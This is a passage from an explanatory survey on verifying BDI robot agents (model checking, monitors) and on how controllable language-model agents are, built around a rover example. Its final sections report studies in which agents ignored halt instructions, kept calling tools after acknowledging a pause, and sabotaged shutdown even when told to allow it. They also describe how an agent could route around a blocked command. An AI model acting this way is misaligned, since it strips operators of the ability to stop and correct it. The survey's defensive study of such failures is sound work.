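Other methods search for tests that reach new parts of a program. *Evolutionary testing* creates new test cases from the most challenging ones so far. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to explore BDI models that generate tests for robots working with people. This covered more code than an established method, according to *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025). For teams of language-model agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) generates tests that should reach each agent, use each permitted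 tool, try each forbidden one and trigger each handover between agents. Like branch coverage, this checks the parts of a system without trying every combination of them.

Timing needs separate tests, because a path records the order of actions but not how long they take. In *Testing BDI-based multi-agent systems using discrete event simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) took a BDI program for keeping 16 drones in formation around a leader and ran it in simulations with different levels of detail. The drones held formation when they all completed their whole reasoning cycle at the same moment, once a second. They lost formation when the simulator scheduled sensing, deliberating and acting separately for each drone, with realistic delays. With those delays, they could hold formation only if they reasoned twice a second.

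The team then ran the unchanged program outside the simulator, running each drone as a separate thread on a desktop computer, and saw errors like those in the detailed simulation. They did not fly real drones. Still, a developer who had used only the simpler simulation would have approved a program that didn't work, however many paths the tests had covered.

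## What can be proved about an agent's decisions before it runs?

A model checker can explore every run of an agent program and print any run that breaks a stated property, so the programmer can see what went wrong. The enormous number of paths through a BDI program doesn't rule this out, because the checker tracks states rather than paths. Suppose a rover tries to grip a rock from above and then from the side, or in the opposite order, and both attempts fail. If it ends up with the same beliefs, goals and plans either way, the checker explores what follows only once.

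### Translating the program or running it

One approach is to translate the agent program into the input language of a general model checker. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) describes how researchers first did this for AgentSpeak. They translated programs in a variant called AgentSpeak(F) into Promela, the input language of Spin, the model checker that NASA used on the Remote Agent. Spin is fast, but it checks the Promela model, not the original program. If the translation gets a detail wrong, such as which intention runs next, a program may pass the check and still fail when it runs.

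The other approach explores the runs of the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI languages whose interpreters use its Java toolkit. The main one is Gwendolen, whose plans look much like AgentSpeak's. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, explain how it works:

1. AJPF runs the agent's interpreter on a special Java virtual machine that can save its place and return to it later.
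2. After each step of the agent's reasoning, AJPF gives the state a number and records whether each statement in the property is true there.
3. Wherever the run could continue in several ways, for instance because a sensor might report different things, AJPF saves its place and tries one of them.
4. When it has followed that option as far as it can, it goes back and tries the next.
5. It checks the resulting graph of states against the property.

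This gives a certification authority evidence about the code that will run on the robot. For a language like GOAL, AJPF uses its own interpreter instead of the usual one, so the two must behave alike for this evidence to hold. AJPF is slow because a single step of an agent's reasoning can involve a great deal of Java. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that took Spin 65 seconds to verify and AJPF nine hours.

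Yang and Holvoet's own language, vGOAL, combines both approaches. It extends GOAL, and its translator computes each next state with the same decision procedure as its interpreter. The finished model then goes to a fast general checker, either NuSMV or, for questions about probability, Storm. They proved that the model behaves as the original specification does, which resolves the main worry about translation.

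### Two properties for the rover

AJPF's property language adds five operators for agents to ordinary temporal logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | Agent a believes f |
| G(a, f) | Agent a has f as a goal |
| I(a, f) | Agent a has f as a goal and has selected a plan for it |
| A(a, f) | The last action that changed the environment was a's action f |
| P(f) | f is there to be perceived in the environment |

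With □ for "at every moment from now on" and ◇ for "eventually", two properties for the rover with a drill might be:

```
1.  □( A(rover, drive)  →  B(rover, bit_up) )

2.  □( B(rover, recall) →  ◇( I(rover, reach(base)) ∨ B(rover, at(base)) ) )
```

The first requires that whenever the rover has just driven, it believes its bit is up. The second requires that if the rover believes it has been recalled, it eventually either intends to reach base or believes it is there.

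The rover's first recall plan, which made it drive off with its bit in the rock, satisfies property 2 because the rover adopts the goal of reaching base. But the plan breaks property 1, and a checker would print the run in which the recall order arrives while the rover is cutting. Someone who checked only property 2 would get a proof that the plan satisfies it, but the rover could still break its drill.

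Property 2 also sets no deadline. AJPF's language has no operator for "at the next step", partly because it isn't obvious what counts as a step in a BDI program, so "turns for home within ten cycles" can't be translated directly. The programmer could make the rover count cycles after a recall and add the belief `overdue` at the eleventh if it has not yet turned for home. The checker could then test □¬B(rover, overdue), though the counter would add states to check.

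### Checking beliefs instead of outcomes

Proving that a rover never breaks its drill would require a model of the drill, the rock and the rover's wheels. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) propose the more modest goal of checking what the agent believes. They check that the agent never believes something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). Similarly, they replace ◇good, "something good eventually happens", with ◇B(agent, good), "the agent eventually believes something good happens". Engineers analyse the motors and other physical controls separately, with methods suited to continuous quantities.

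The checker still needs a description of what the agent might perceive. Dennis and colleagues take the possible percepts from the program and have the checker try every combination. The simple rover's five yes-or-no readings give 32 combinations after every action, including odd ones such as "at base" immediately after "at the site". If a property holds for all of them, it holds in any terrain.

The main advantage is that the assumptions are visible as separate formulas. When engineers model the robot and its surroundings together, assumptions about friction or sensor accuracy end up deep inside the model, where even the modellers may overlook them. If the checker has proved property 1, and the engineers assume that the rover believes its bit is up exactly when the bit is up, it follows logically that the rover never drives with its bit down. If they later fit a worse sensor, they have to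 recheck the assumption but don't have to repeat the model checking.

When a belief is false, the proof guarantees nothing about the outcome. If the bit sensor sticks at "up", the rover drives off and snaps the bit without violating property 1. An agent can also satisfy a property through ignorance. Dennis and colleagues print their safety formula as □B(agent, ¬bad), which strictly requires the agent to believe at all times that nothing bad is happening. AJPF accepts only simple statements inside B, so the form to check is □¬B(agent, bad), which requires only that the agent never believe something bad is happening. A rover with no tilt sensor satisfies □¬B(rover, tipping_over) even while it is tipping over.

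To limit the number of states, Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous in their satellite study, so percepts and messages change only when the agent acts. Such a proof therefore does not cover a recall command that arrives between two reasoning steps, although the order in which events reach a BDI agent can change what it does.

Still, checking beliefs shows whether the software would make the choices expected of a competent human operator with the same information. This matters to a regulator, though it doesn't establish whether the rover is safe.

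### A search robot, satellites and a car

Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three systems. They give state counts and running times only for the satellites.

**Search and rescue.** A robot searches a grid of 3 by 3 squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved this property:

```
□( B(s, can_leave) → ( B(s, found) ∨ B(s, area_empty) ) )
```

The searcher, s, believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that a searcher that never believes it sees a person eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, the team had to assume that the sensor and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. A theorem prover then completed the argument automatically. The proof fails if the person can move, because they could keep moving to squares the robot has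 already searched.

A second robot lifts the rubble until its sensors detect that the person is clear. They might never detect this, so nobody could prove that the robot eventually believes the person is free. AJPF did prove that once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

One program controlled satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. It was written without verification in mind and had already been tested in simulation and on hardware. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes, with two fuel lines per thruster. A separate component turns readings such as "fuel pressure is 65.3" into beliefs such as "this thruster is broken". The team used the list of possible beliefs as its percepts.

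| Agent and conditions | Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no failures | If planning and carrying out the plan succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, only thruster x can fail | The same, if changing fuel lines also works and no failure forces it to abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any thruster can fail | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
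| Leader of four satellites | If all four respond, it eventually believes they are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, changing formation | If all four respond, whenever it believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The analysis revealed missing plans for information that changes very quickly. For example, a satellite could learn that a thruster had broken after it had already aborted its manoeuvre, or that a thruster it had just repaired was broken again. The tests had missed these cases, even though they included a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures, and the team added the plans. This is the study's best evidence that the method is worth the effort, because it found errors in code that already seemed to work.

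**Cruise control.** Sarah Loos and colleagues had proved that cars don't collide if each one accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front, which they calculated from the cars' speeds, braking limits and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with further aims, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left-hand lane after overtaking, and had to show that these never override the rule. They used AJPF to prove □(A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe)), meaning that the car accelerates only when it believes it is safe to do so, along with similar properties for changing lanes, and they report no errors. The first proof covers the physics and the second covers the decisions, but combining them relies on the car's sensors and software to calculate the belief `safe` correctly.

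### Proving that a robot makes the ethical choice

The same method can check a component that vetoes other components' decisions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studied a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to a robot and removes all but the most ethical. The engine compares actions first by harm to humans and then by harm to the robot. It ranks falling into a hole as worse than a collision, so the robot may bump into a person to stop them falling into a hole.

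The team first put a robot and two simulated humans on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its destination, but it couldn't prove that both humans always stayed out of the hole. One was always safe, but the other fell in with a probability of about 72%, usually because the hole lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. AJPF did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

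Next, the team checked the engine by itself, with four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. Across the four actions, that makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and AJPF checked them all. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative is at least as bad by its ranking.

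The proof shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly, but a person chose those priorities, and a simulator makes the predictions. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can approve a harmless move that leaves the robot with only bad options. Designers who add such an engine to the rover must decide how high to rank obeying a recall order. If it ranks below preventing harm to people, a false prediction of harm could make the rover ignore the order without invalidating the proof.

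### When there are too many states

The satellite results show how quickly the work of verification grows. The team also wanted to prove that a satellite reaches its position when all three thrusters can break and be repaired, but the structure AJPF had to build was too large to finish in a reasonable time, so they limited the proof to one thruster.

Dennis and colleagues had AJPF build its graph of states and export it to Spin. For a simple property of the satellite leader, this took 5 minutes 19 seconds, against 5 minutes 25 seconds with AJPF alone. For the most complicated of six properties, AJPF ran out of memory for its call stack, while Spin needed only 22 seconds once it had the graph. Building the graph took nearly all the time, so this approach saves the most time when the graph is built once for many properties. AJPF took almost 37 minutes to check the first five properties. By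 the paper's figures, Spin could check all six in about ten minutes using one graph with all the necessary statements.

The number of states explodes whichever checker is used. Yang and Holvoet applied vGOAL to three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. When each robot had one delivery to make, the model had 1,799 states and took a minute and a half to build. When each had three deliveries, one model had 45,743 states, about 25 times as many, and took nearly seven hours to build. NuSMV then took 24 minutes to check two properties.

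Their shortcut relies on there being only two kinds of delivery, however many deliveries a robot has. They check each robot alone with one delivery of each kind, and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in all 2³ = 8 combinations. If this turns up an error, the full specification is faulty. If it doesn't, the specification may still contain an error that only a longer sequence of deliveries would expose, so the shortcut can't replace the full check.

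### Learned perception and new plans

A belief such as "the route is clear" increasingly comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. In an example from the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, a car mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. They also argue that an error rate alone is not enough, because mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

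One response is to limit what the network decides. In the architecture for hazardous environments that Luckcuck and colleagues proposed in 2022, machine learning handles narrow jobs such as classifying images, while a BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next. AJPF can check the agent's code in advance, so the checking doesn't slow the robot down. Properties of the agent's decisions can therefore still be proved, but if the network misclassifies an image with high confidence, the agent will still form a false belief.

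Another response is to quantify the unreliability. Dennis and colleagues modelled a drone whose radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time, and exported the model to Prism, a probabilistic model checker. In a simple version, the drone took evasive action in 90% of the cases where a collision was possible. In a fuller version, with take-off procedures and instructions to land or change heading, the figure fell to 30%, although the radar was just as reliable. The drop came from how the agent's tasks interacted, so multiplying component reliabilities could easily have missed it.

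Tools can also check a neural network directly against a specification. Farrell and colleagues report active work on these tools, but they say that getting from a verified network to a guarantee about the whole system is an open problem. Even writing the specification is hard, because "avoid collisions with pedestrians" requires a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

AJPF's proof covers only the plan library it examined, so it no longer applies if the rover later obtains a plan from a planner or from another agent's message. Dennis and colleagues suggest building verification into the agent so that it can check a new plan against its safety constraints before adopting it, but AJPF is so slow that the rover might wait an hour for the result. A verified filter such as the consequence engine seems more practical. Its proof used abstract actions, so the proof applies wherever an action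 came from, but it still depends on the engine's predictions being accurate.

### Watching the agent while it runs

Since proofs made in advance depend on assumptions, engineers can also monitor the running system. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, do this for robots that use ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages. Their method has four main parts:

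1. Engineers write a contract of assumptions and guarantees for each component.
2. They check that the components fit together. If the first component's guarantee implies the second one's assumption, and so on down the chain, then correct input to the first eventually leads to the guaranteed output from the last.
3. They verify each component with whatever method suits it, such as model checking for a BDI agent and testing for a neural network.
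4. A tool called VANDA turns the guarantees into monitors, which read the components' messages and report any violation.

The main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. One requirement, much like a recall order, is that the rover must abandon its mission and return to the entrance if the radiation at a waypoint is too high. A monitor could compare the agent's commands with the radiation readings and raise an alarm if the rover headed for another waypoint instead.

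Such a monitor would also catch mistakes introduced by a new plan or a late change to the code, because it checks what the agent does rather than how it decides. But it can't detect that a rover has failed to return "eventually", since the rover might still return later, so the requirement needs a deadline. It also checks only messages, so it won't flag a false radiation reading if the rest of the system responds to it correctly. VANDA's monitors check only guarantees, so if a component fails because its surroundings violated an assumption, the alarm may point to the wrong cause.

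An alarm doesn't stop the rover either, unless the designer connects the monitor to something that can block commands or start the drive home. The designer then has to verify that response separately, for the same reason that a recall needs its own plans.

Farrell and colleagues describe a project on clearing space debris that combined proofs, simulation, monitors and a physical robot arm. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had injected. The physical tests also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware. According to the workshop report, how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one convincing safety argument is still unresolved. Its roadmap puts reusable patterns for such arguments ten to twenty years away, and systems that verify themselves while running more than twenty years away.

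## How predictable and controllable are agents built on language models?

In a language-model agent, a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) writes each step while the agent is working, and an ordinary program carries it out. There is therefore no plan library for a checker to examine before the agent runs.

### The loop

Builders call the program around the model a *harness*. In outline, Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the following loop:

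1. The harness sends the model a request containing its instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the task so far.
2. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call such as `drive(south, site)`.
3. The harness checks whether it may run the call, and runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the history and sends the next request.

In simple harnesses, a reply without a tool call ends the task. The loop can also end when the operator presses Stop or the agent reaches a limit on spending or steps (about 100 steps in Joshi's own harness).

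The pattern goes back to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. They prompted a model to alternate between thoughts, which are reasoning in words, and actions, which are tool calls, so that each result could inform the next thought. A ReAct rover might work like this:

| Step | Thought | Tool call | Result added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the route before leaving | `look(north)` | Rockfall across the track |
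| 2 | The south route may be open | `drive(south, site)` | Arrived at site |
| 3 | Rock1 is within reach | `core(rock1)` | Core taken |
| 4 | The core belongs at base | `drive(south, base)` | Arrived at base |

The AgentSpeak rover needed a plan for each route and a context condition to choose between them. The rover built on a language model needs no written plan for rockfalls, which is the design's main attraction, but this also means an operator can't look up in advance what the rover will do when it meets one.

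A later method, ReWOO, makes the plan visible again. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes how the model writes a complete plan, with placeholders for results it doesn't have yet, before the program calls any tools. An operator can read this plan and reject it, as with a STRIPS plan. But if the site turns out to be empty, the model has to write a new plan.

### Beliefs, plans and commitment in the loop

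The loop fits Wooldridge's abstract model of an agent. The internal state is the history, *next* appends each result to it, and *action* is the model's reply. Nowaczyk also maps the parts of a BDI agent onto the loop, with beliefs corresponding to the agent's memory, desires to its goals and limits, and intentions to its current plan and pending tool calls.

A Jason agent that receives a *tell* message stores a belief until something removes it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that a language model does not store facts this way. A fact in the request affects the model only while it remains in the request, and retraining the model to include the fact is slow and expensive.

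This matters on long tasks because when the history becomes too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. If the recall order was in the older part and the summary omits it, the rover resumes its work, like the earlier rover without a *recalled* flag. Joshi's remedy for standing rules is to have the harness restore them from their original source after each compaction, and a recall order needs the same treatment.

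The model also generates plans instead of selecting them from a library. It can combine its tools in ways no programmer thought of, and because it chooses its words partly at random, the same request can produce different plans. Passing a test today is therefore weaker evidence of how the rover will behave tomorrow than it would be for a Jason agent with the same inputs and timing. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes that safety-critical systems may have to fail no more than about once in 10⁸ hours, or roughly 11,000 years, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this.

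The loop does not enforce commitment. The model chooses again at every step, and a line such as "first collect Rock1" is only more input text. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that a task field does not mean the same as a BDI commitment unless the running system records why the commitment is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, suspend or abandon it.

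Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested what such a record adds. The agent played interactive puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Ordinary code, called the "Executive", stored the agent's beliefs and plans, and the model could only submit proposals in a fixed format. The Executive accepted a rule about the game only after a prediction logged in advance matched what happened. In some runs, Arjmandi switched off the stored plan. The program still computed the plan the full system would have adopted, hid it from the model, and compared the agent's moves with it.

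The agent's abandonment score was 0.00 with the stored plan and 1.00 without it. A score of 1.00 means that the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step. The comparison used one game and three runs per version, and one of the runs without a stored plan produced nothing to measure. The agent without a stored plan was also scored against a plan it had never seen, which makes the result less surprising. No version completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. The experiment is good evidence that code can hold a model to a plan, but it doesn't show that this makes the agent more successful.

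### Does a language model have beliefs or intentions?

One objection to all these comparisons is that a language model doesn't really believe or intend anything. Bădică and colleagues ask whether a model can "genuinely" believe or desire, or only simulates these states by matching patterns in text. They think it relatively clear that models have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, but acknowledge that the debate continues. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) calls the lack of intentionality one of the major limitations of language models as speakers, and proposes a BDI agent as the missing "intentional brain".

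The usual reply is that BDI programs don't have human beliefs either. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, separate the philosophical and logical accounts of BDI from its implementation, where beliefs, desires and intentions are the program's main data structures. For example, the AgentSpeak rover's belief `at(base)` is a stored term. Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Hourglass* that people need concepts like belief and intention to understand, design and control agents, whatever the underlying technology. Agiollo and Omicini worry that builders of language-model agents increasingly ignore these concepts.

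This reply deals with the philosophical objection, but a practical difference remains. In Jason, an intention is the stack of plans that the interpreter executes, so anyone who reads the stack learns what the agent is set to do. If a language-model rover writes "I intend to return to base", no mechanism connects that sentence to its next tool call. It helps an operator to know whether the program is built to act on such a record, as it is with Arjmandi's stored plan but not with a to-do list in the history.

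### Asking a running agent to stop

Suppose a recall order arrives while the rover is taking a core, and the `core` tool runs for ten minutes. Unless the harness can interrupt the tool, it must wait for the tool to finish before sending the order to the model in the next request. The model's reply then determines how the rover responds.

The model may make bad decisions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, defines an "interruption failure" as an agent continuing after an explicit signal to stop, pause or cancel. This includes agents that acknowledge the pause in words but keep calling tools.

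In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) observed agents that were told to halt partway through a task. Each agent had to check a server's health and write a summary, choosing its own commands to look at disk space, memory and so on. After its first or second command, it received a notice to halt, either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

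| Model | Where the halt appeared | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second experiment | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first experiment, the agents ran about two and a half more commands on average after the halt, which was roughly the rest of the job. When the halt was in the conversation, they tended to finish the job before mentioning the halt.

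There is some reason to ignore a halt instruction in a command's output, since anyone who controls a web page or a server could plant one there. Joshi's rules treat all such text as data and reserve authority for messages that the operator types. This reason doesn't apply to a halt instruction in the conversation. These models are well behind the best current ones, so we can infer little from the percentages about an agent built today. The difference between models is more informative, because an operator who had tested only Gemini would have been badly wrong about GPT-4o-mini.

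Timing also made a large difference. When a notice at login told automated agents to keep out, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, and four models, including GPT-4o-mini, withdrew in 66 of 80 trials overall. The task was simpler than the health check, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that these models were easier to stop before they started a job than partway through it.

An operator may want to redirect the agent instead of stopping it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a site, and changed each request, by default 60% of the way through. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, satisfied the final request in 91 tasks (55%). The other five did so in 22% to 44% of tasks.

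Opus met the full request in only 22 tasks without the extra message, so it was clearly using the new information when the message was included. The comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were due to the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Either kind of failure would be a nuisance when a rover is told to fetch Rock2 instead of Rock1, but an operator issuing a recall needs something more reliable than a message the model may not follow.

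### A model inside the BDI cycle

One way to make an agent more predictable and controllable is to leave the decisions to a BDI interpreter and give the language model a narrower job. Agiollo and Omicini sort the research on machine learning in BDI agents by whether the learned model serves beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. For example, a neural network can turn camera images into beliefs, or a learned policy can choose an action when no plan applies. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes adding language models to Lilobot, a conversational agent for child helpline training, to improve its understanding and replies while its rules still controlled the scenario.

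NatBDI, which Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, introduced, uses a model to match plans to beliefs. Both are in English. A plan for the rover might be:

```
IF your task is to collect Rock1
CONSIDERING the north route is blocked
    AND the battery is nearly full
THEN:
drive to the site by the south route,
PLAN TO core the rock
```

The words "PLAN TO" mark a sub-goal. Suppose the rover's beliefs include "boulders cover the northern track" and "charge is at 95%". A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares every belief with every condition. If B is the set of beliefs and C the set of conditions, the plan is applicable when

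```
for every c in C, there is some b in B such that b implies c
```

If no plan is applicable, a policy learned by trial and error chooses the next action.

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. One task was to find a non-living thing and put it in a container. The other was to melt a substance, which takes many more steps.

| Task | Variations | Score with the learned policy alone | Score with all written plans |
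|---|---|---|---|
| Find a non-living thing | 75 | 0.66 | 0.98 (30 plans) |
| Melt a substance | 9 | 0.03 | 0.67 (13 plans) |

The team based the plans on known solutions, so some improvement was to be expected. More surprisingly, the results depended heavily on the model that matched sentences. With the same 13 plans, the melting score was 0.23 with a model of 22 million parameters, 0.33 with 110 million and 0.67 with 355 million. Current language models are far larger and would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, reading the plan library is no longer enough to predict what such an agent will do, because the operator must also guess how the model will interpret each sentence.

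To handle a recall, the programmer can add a plan with the condition "the operator has recalled you" and put it ahead of the others. But if the operator writes "we need you back here", the model must infer the condition from that message. If it doesn't, the rover chooses another plan or falls back on its learned policy. NatBDI also replaces all its beliefs with new observations after each action. This works in ScienceWorld, which describes the full state every time, but the rover would lose an order sent only once after its next action, so the programmer would have to store the order separately.

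ChatBDI uses a model only as an interpreter between people and existing Jason agents. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, explain how it handles a sentence:

1. It asks the agent for its vocabulary, meaning the terms that appear in its beliefs and plans.
2. It finds the term closest in meaning to the sentence. If none is close enough, it tells the user that the agent hasn't understood.
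3. A language model decides what kind of message the sentence is, such as *tell* or *ask*, and fills in the details of the chosen term.
4. The agent receives an ordinary Jason message and processes it in its usual reasoning cycle.

In ChatBDI's design, the BDI plans make the decisions and the language model is a "language actuator", although Bădică and colleagues describe the model as the agent's core reasoning engine.

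The translation is the weak point. In tests on sentences from ten subject areas, ChatBDI found the right term 82.9% of the time. The models identified the right kind of message in 63.6% of cases and produced exactly the right content in 25.2%. The best model for each step reached over 90% for the kind of message and 45% for the content. Some of the errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks. A full translation took about ten seconds on a laptop. The tests covered sentences that gave or requested information, but not orders to achieve a goal.

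Suppose the operator types "come back to base now" to the rover with the repaired recall plan. ChatBDI should translate this as *tell* `recall`, which triggers that plan. But the sentence is also close to `reach(base)`, and if ChatBDI translates it as *achieve* `reach(base)`, the rover adds this goal to its existing ones and may drive off with the bit still in the rock. The repair removed this fault from the recall plan, but a proof about that plan would not rule it out here, because the plan never runs.

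A button that always sends `recall` avoids the problem, and the operator can still use free conversation for less urgent matters. Having fewer possible commands also helps. Gatti and colleagues mention a robot by Frering and colleagues in which a language model passes only one command, `goto(X, Y)`, to the BDI agent.

### Explicit rules around the model

The opposite arrangement lets the model propose goals and steps while ordinary code decides what happens to them. Nowaczyk recommends three kinds of rule, which on the rover might be:

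| Kind of rule | What it decides | Example on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption filter | Which proposed goals become intentions | Accept a trip only if the charge covers it and there is no recall |
| Execution monitor | Whether the situation still supports an intention | Halt the drive if the rover tilts by more than 20 degrees |
| Reconsideration policy | When the model should plan again | Ask for a new plan after a failed tool call |

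These rules restore the commitment that the loop lacks, and play the same roles as Wooldridge's *filter* and the reconsideration settings in Tileworld. Nowaczyk presents them as a design rather than an experimental result, and illustrates them with an imagined agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles. If any check fails, the agent takes no action, briefly explains the problem and passes it to a person.

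On such a rover, a recall doesn't have to go through the model at all:

1. The harness records the recall outside the history, where compaction can't remove it.
2. It cancels the queued tool calls and stops the drill.
3. It discards any reply that the model is still writing, since that reply is based on the situation before the recall. Without this step, the rover could repeat the mistake of the layered rover that accepted an outdated plan from its deliberator.
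4. Ordinary code raises the bit and drives home. If the route is blocked, the code can ask the model for another, but it accepts only driving commands.

Munirathinam tested a simple version of the stop, in which an interceptor read every tool result and ended the loop as soon as it found the halt notice. It stopped all 120 runs that contained the notice, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. When the same models received the notice without the interceptor, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agents took a total of 195 actions after receiving it.

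Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from how the system was built, so it tests the engineering and not the models' behaviour. The interceptor also had only to end the agent's loop on a task with simulated tools, whereas a recalled rover might have to raise its drill and drive back. Because the interceptor reacted to text in a tool's output, anyone able to insert that text could have stopped the agent, so a rover's harness should take recall commands from the operator's own channel.

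Even a simple stop is hard to build well. Joshi's rule is that after a stop, no new tool may start and no new request may go to the model. His own harness passed the tests for this rule but failed the checklist item on stopping, because at least one other part of the item didn't hold. Of the 30 checklist items, 11 held, 14 failed and 5 were untested. One fault he describes is a command that keeps running after the reply that started it has been discarded. On the rover, this could leave a drill turning when the program is no longer tracking it.

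Rules of this kind also restore some of the guarantees lost by using a language model. A model checker can't list everything a language model might write, but it can treat the model as a source of arbitrary proposals and check the rules against all of them, as in the proof about the consequence engine. A programmer might then be able to prove that the harness never runs a sampling command after a recall, whichever model is in use. How well the rover does its ordinary work would still depend on the model.

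### How much depends on the model

Given the same task and tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the halt in a command's output, while GPT-4o-mini never did. An operator who replaces the rover's model can therefore change how the rover responds to a recall without changing its instructions, tools or harness. In a BDI agent, a comparable change would require different plans, which someone could read.

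Some models go beyond ignoring a request to stop and actively resist being shut down. Munirathinam cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2025), who ran language models in an isolated command-line environment and warned them mid-task that the environment would shut down before they could finish. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. Some did this even when clearly instructed to allow the shutdown, at rates as high as 97%.

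These agents are useful because they work around obstacles, as the rover did when it found the south route. This becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a rule. If the harness blocks `drive` after a recall but leaves the rover a general tool for running commands, the model might send signals to the motors directly. An AgentSpeak rover whose `drive` action fails can only try the other plans in its library. The designer of a language-model agent has to consider everything its tools make possible, which is a strong reason to give the agent few, narrow tools.

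If the harness fails to control the agent, the operator can still act from outside the loop. Munirathinam's backstops are killing the process, revoking the agent's credentials and cutting its network connection, which all work regardless of what the model outputs. They have to take effect quickly, because an agent that takes a step every five seconds could take six more steps during a 30-second delay. They also leave work unfinished, so a rover halted this way would still need separate code to raise its drill bit and drive it home.
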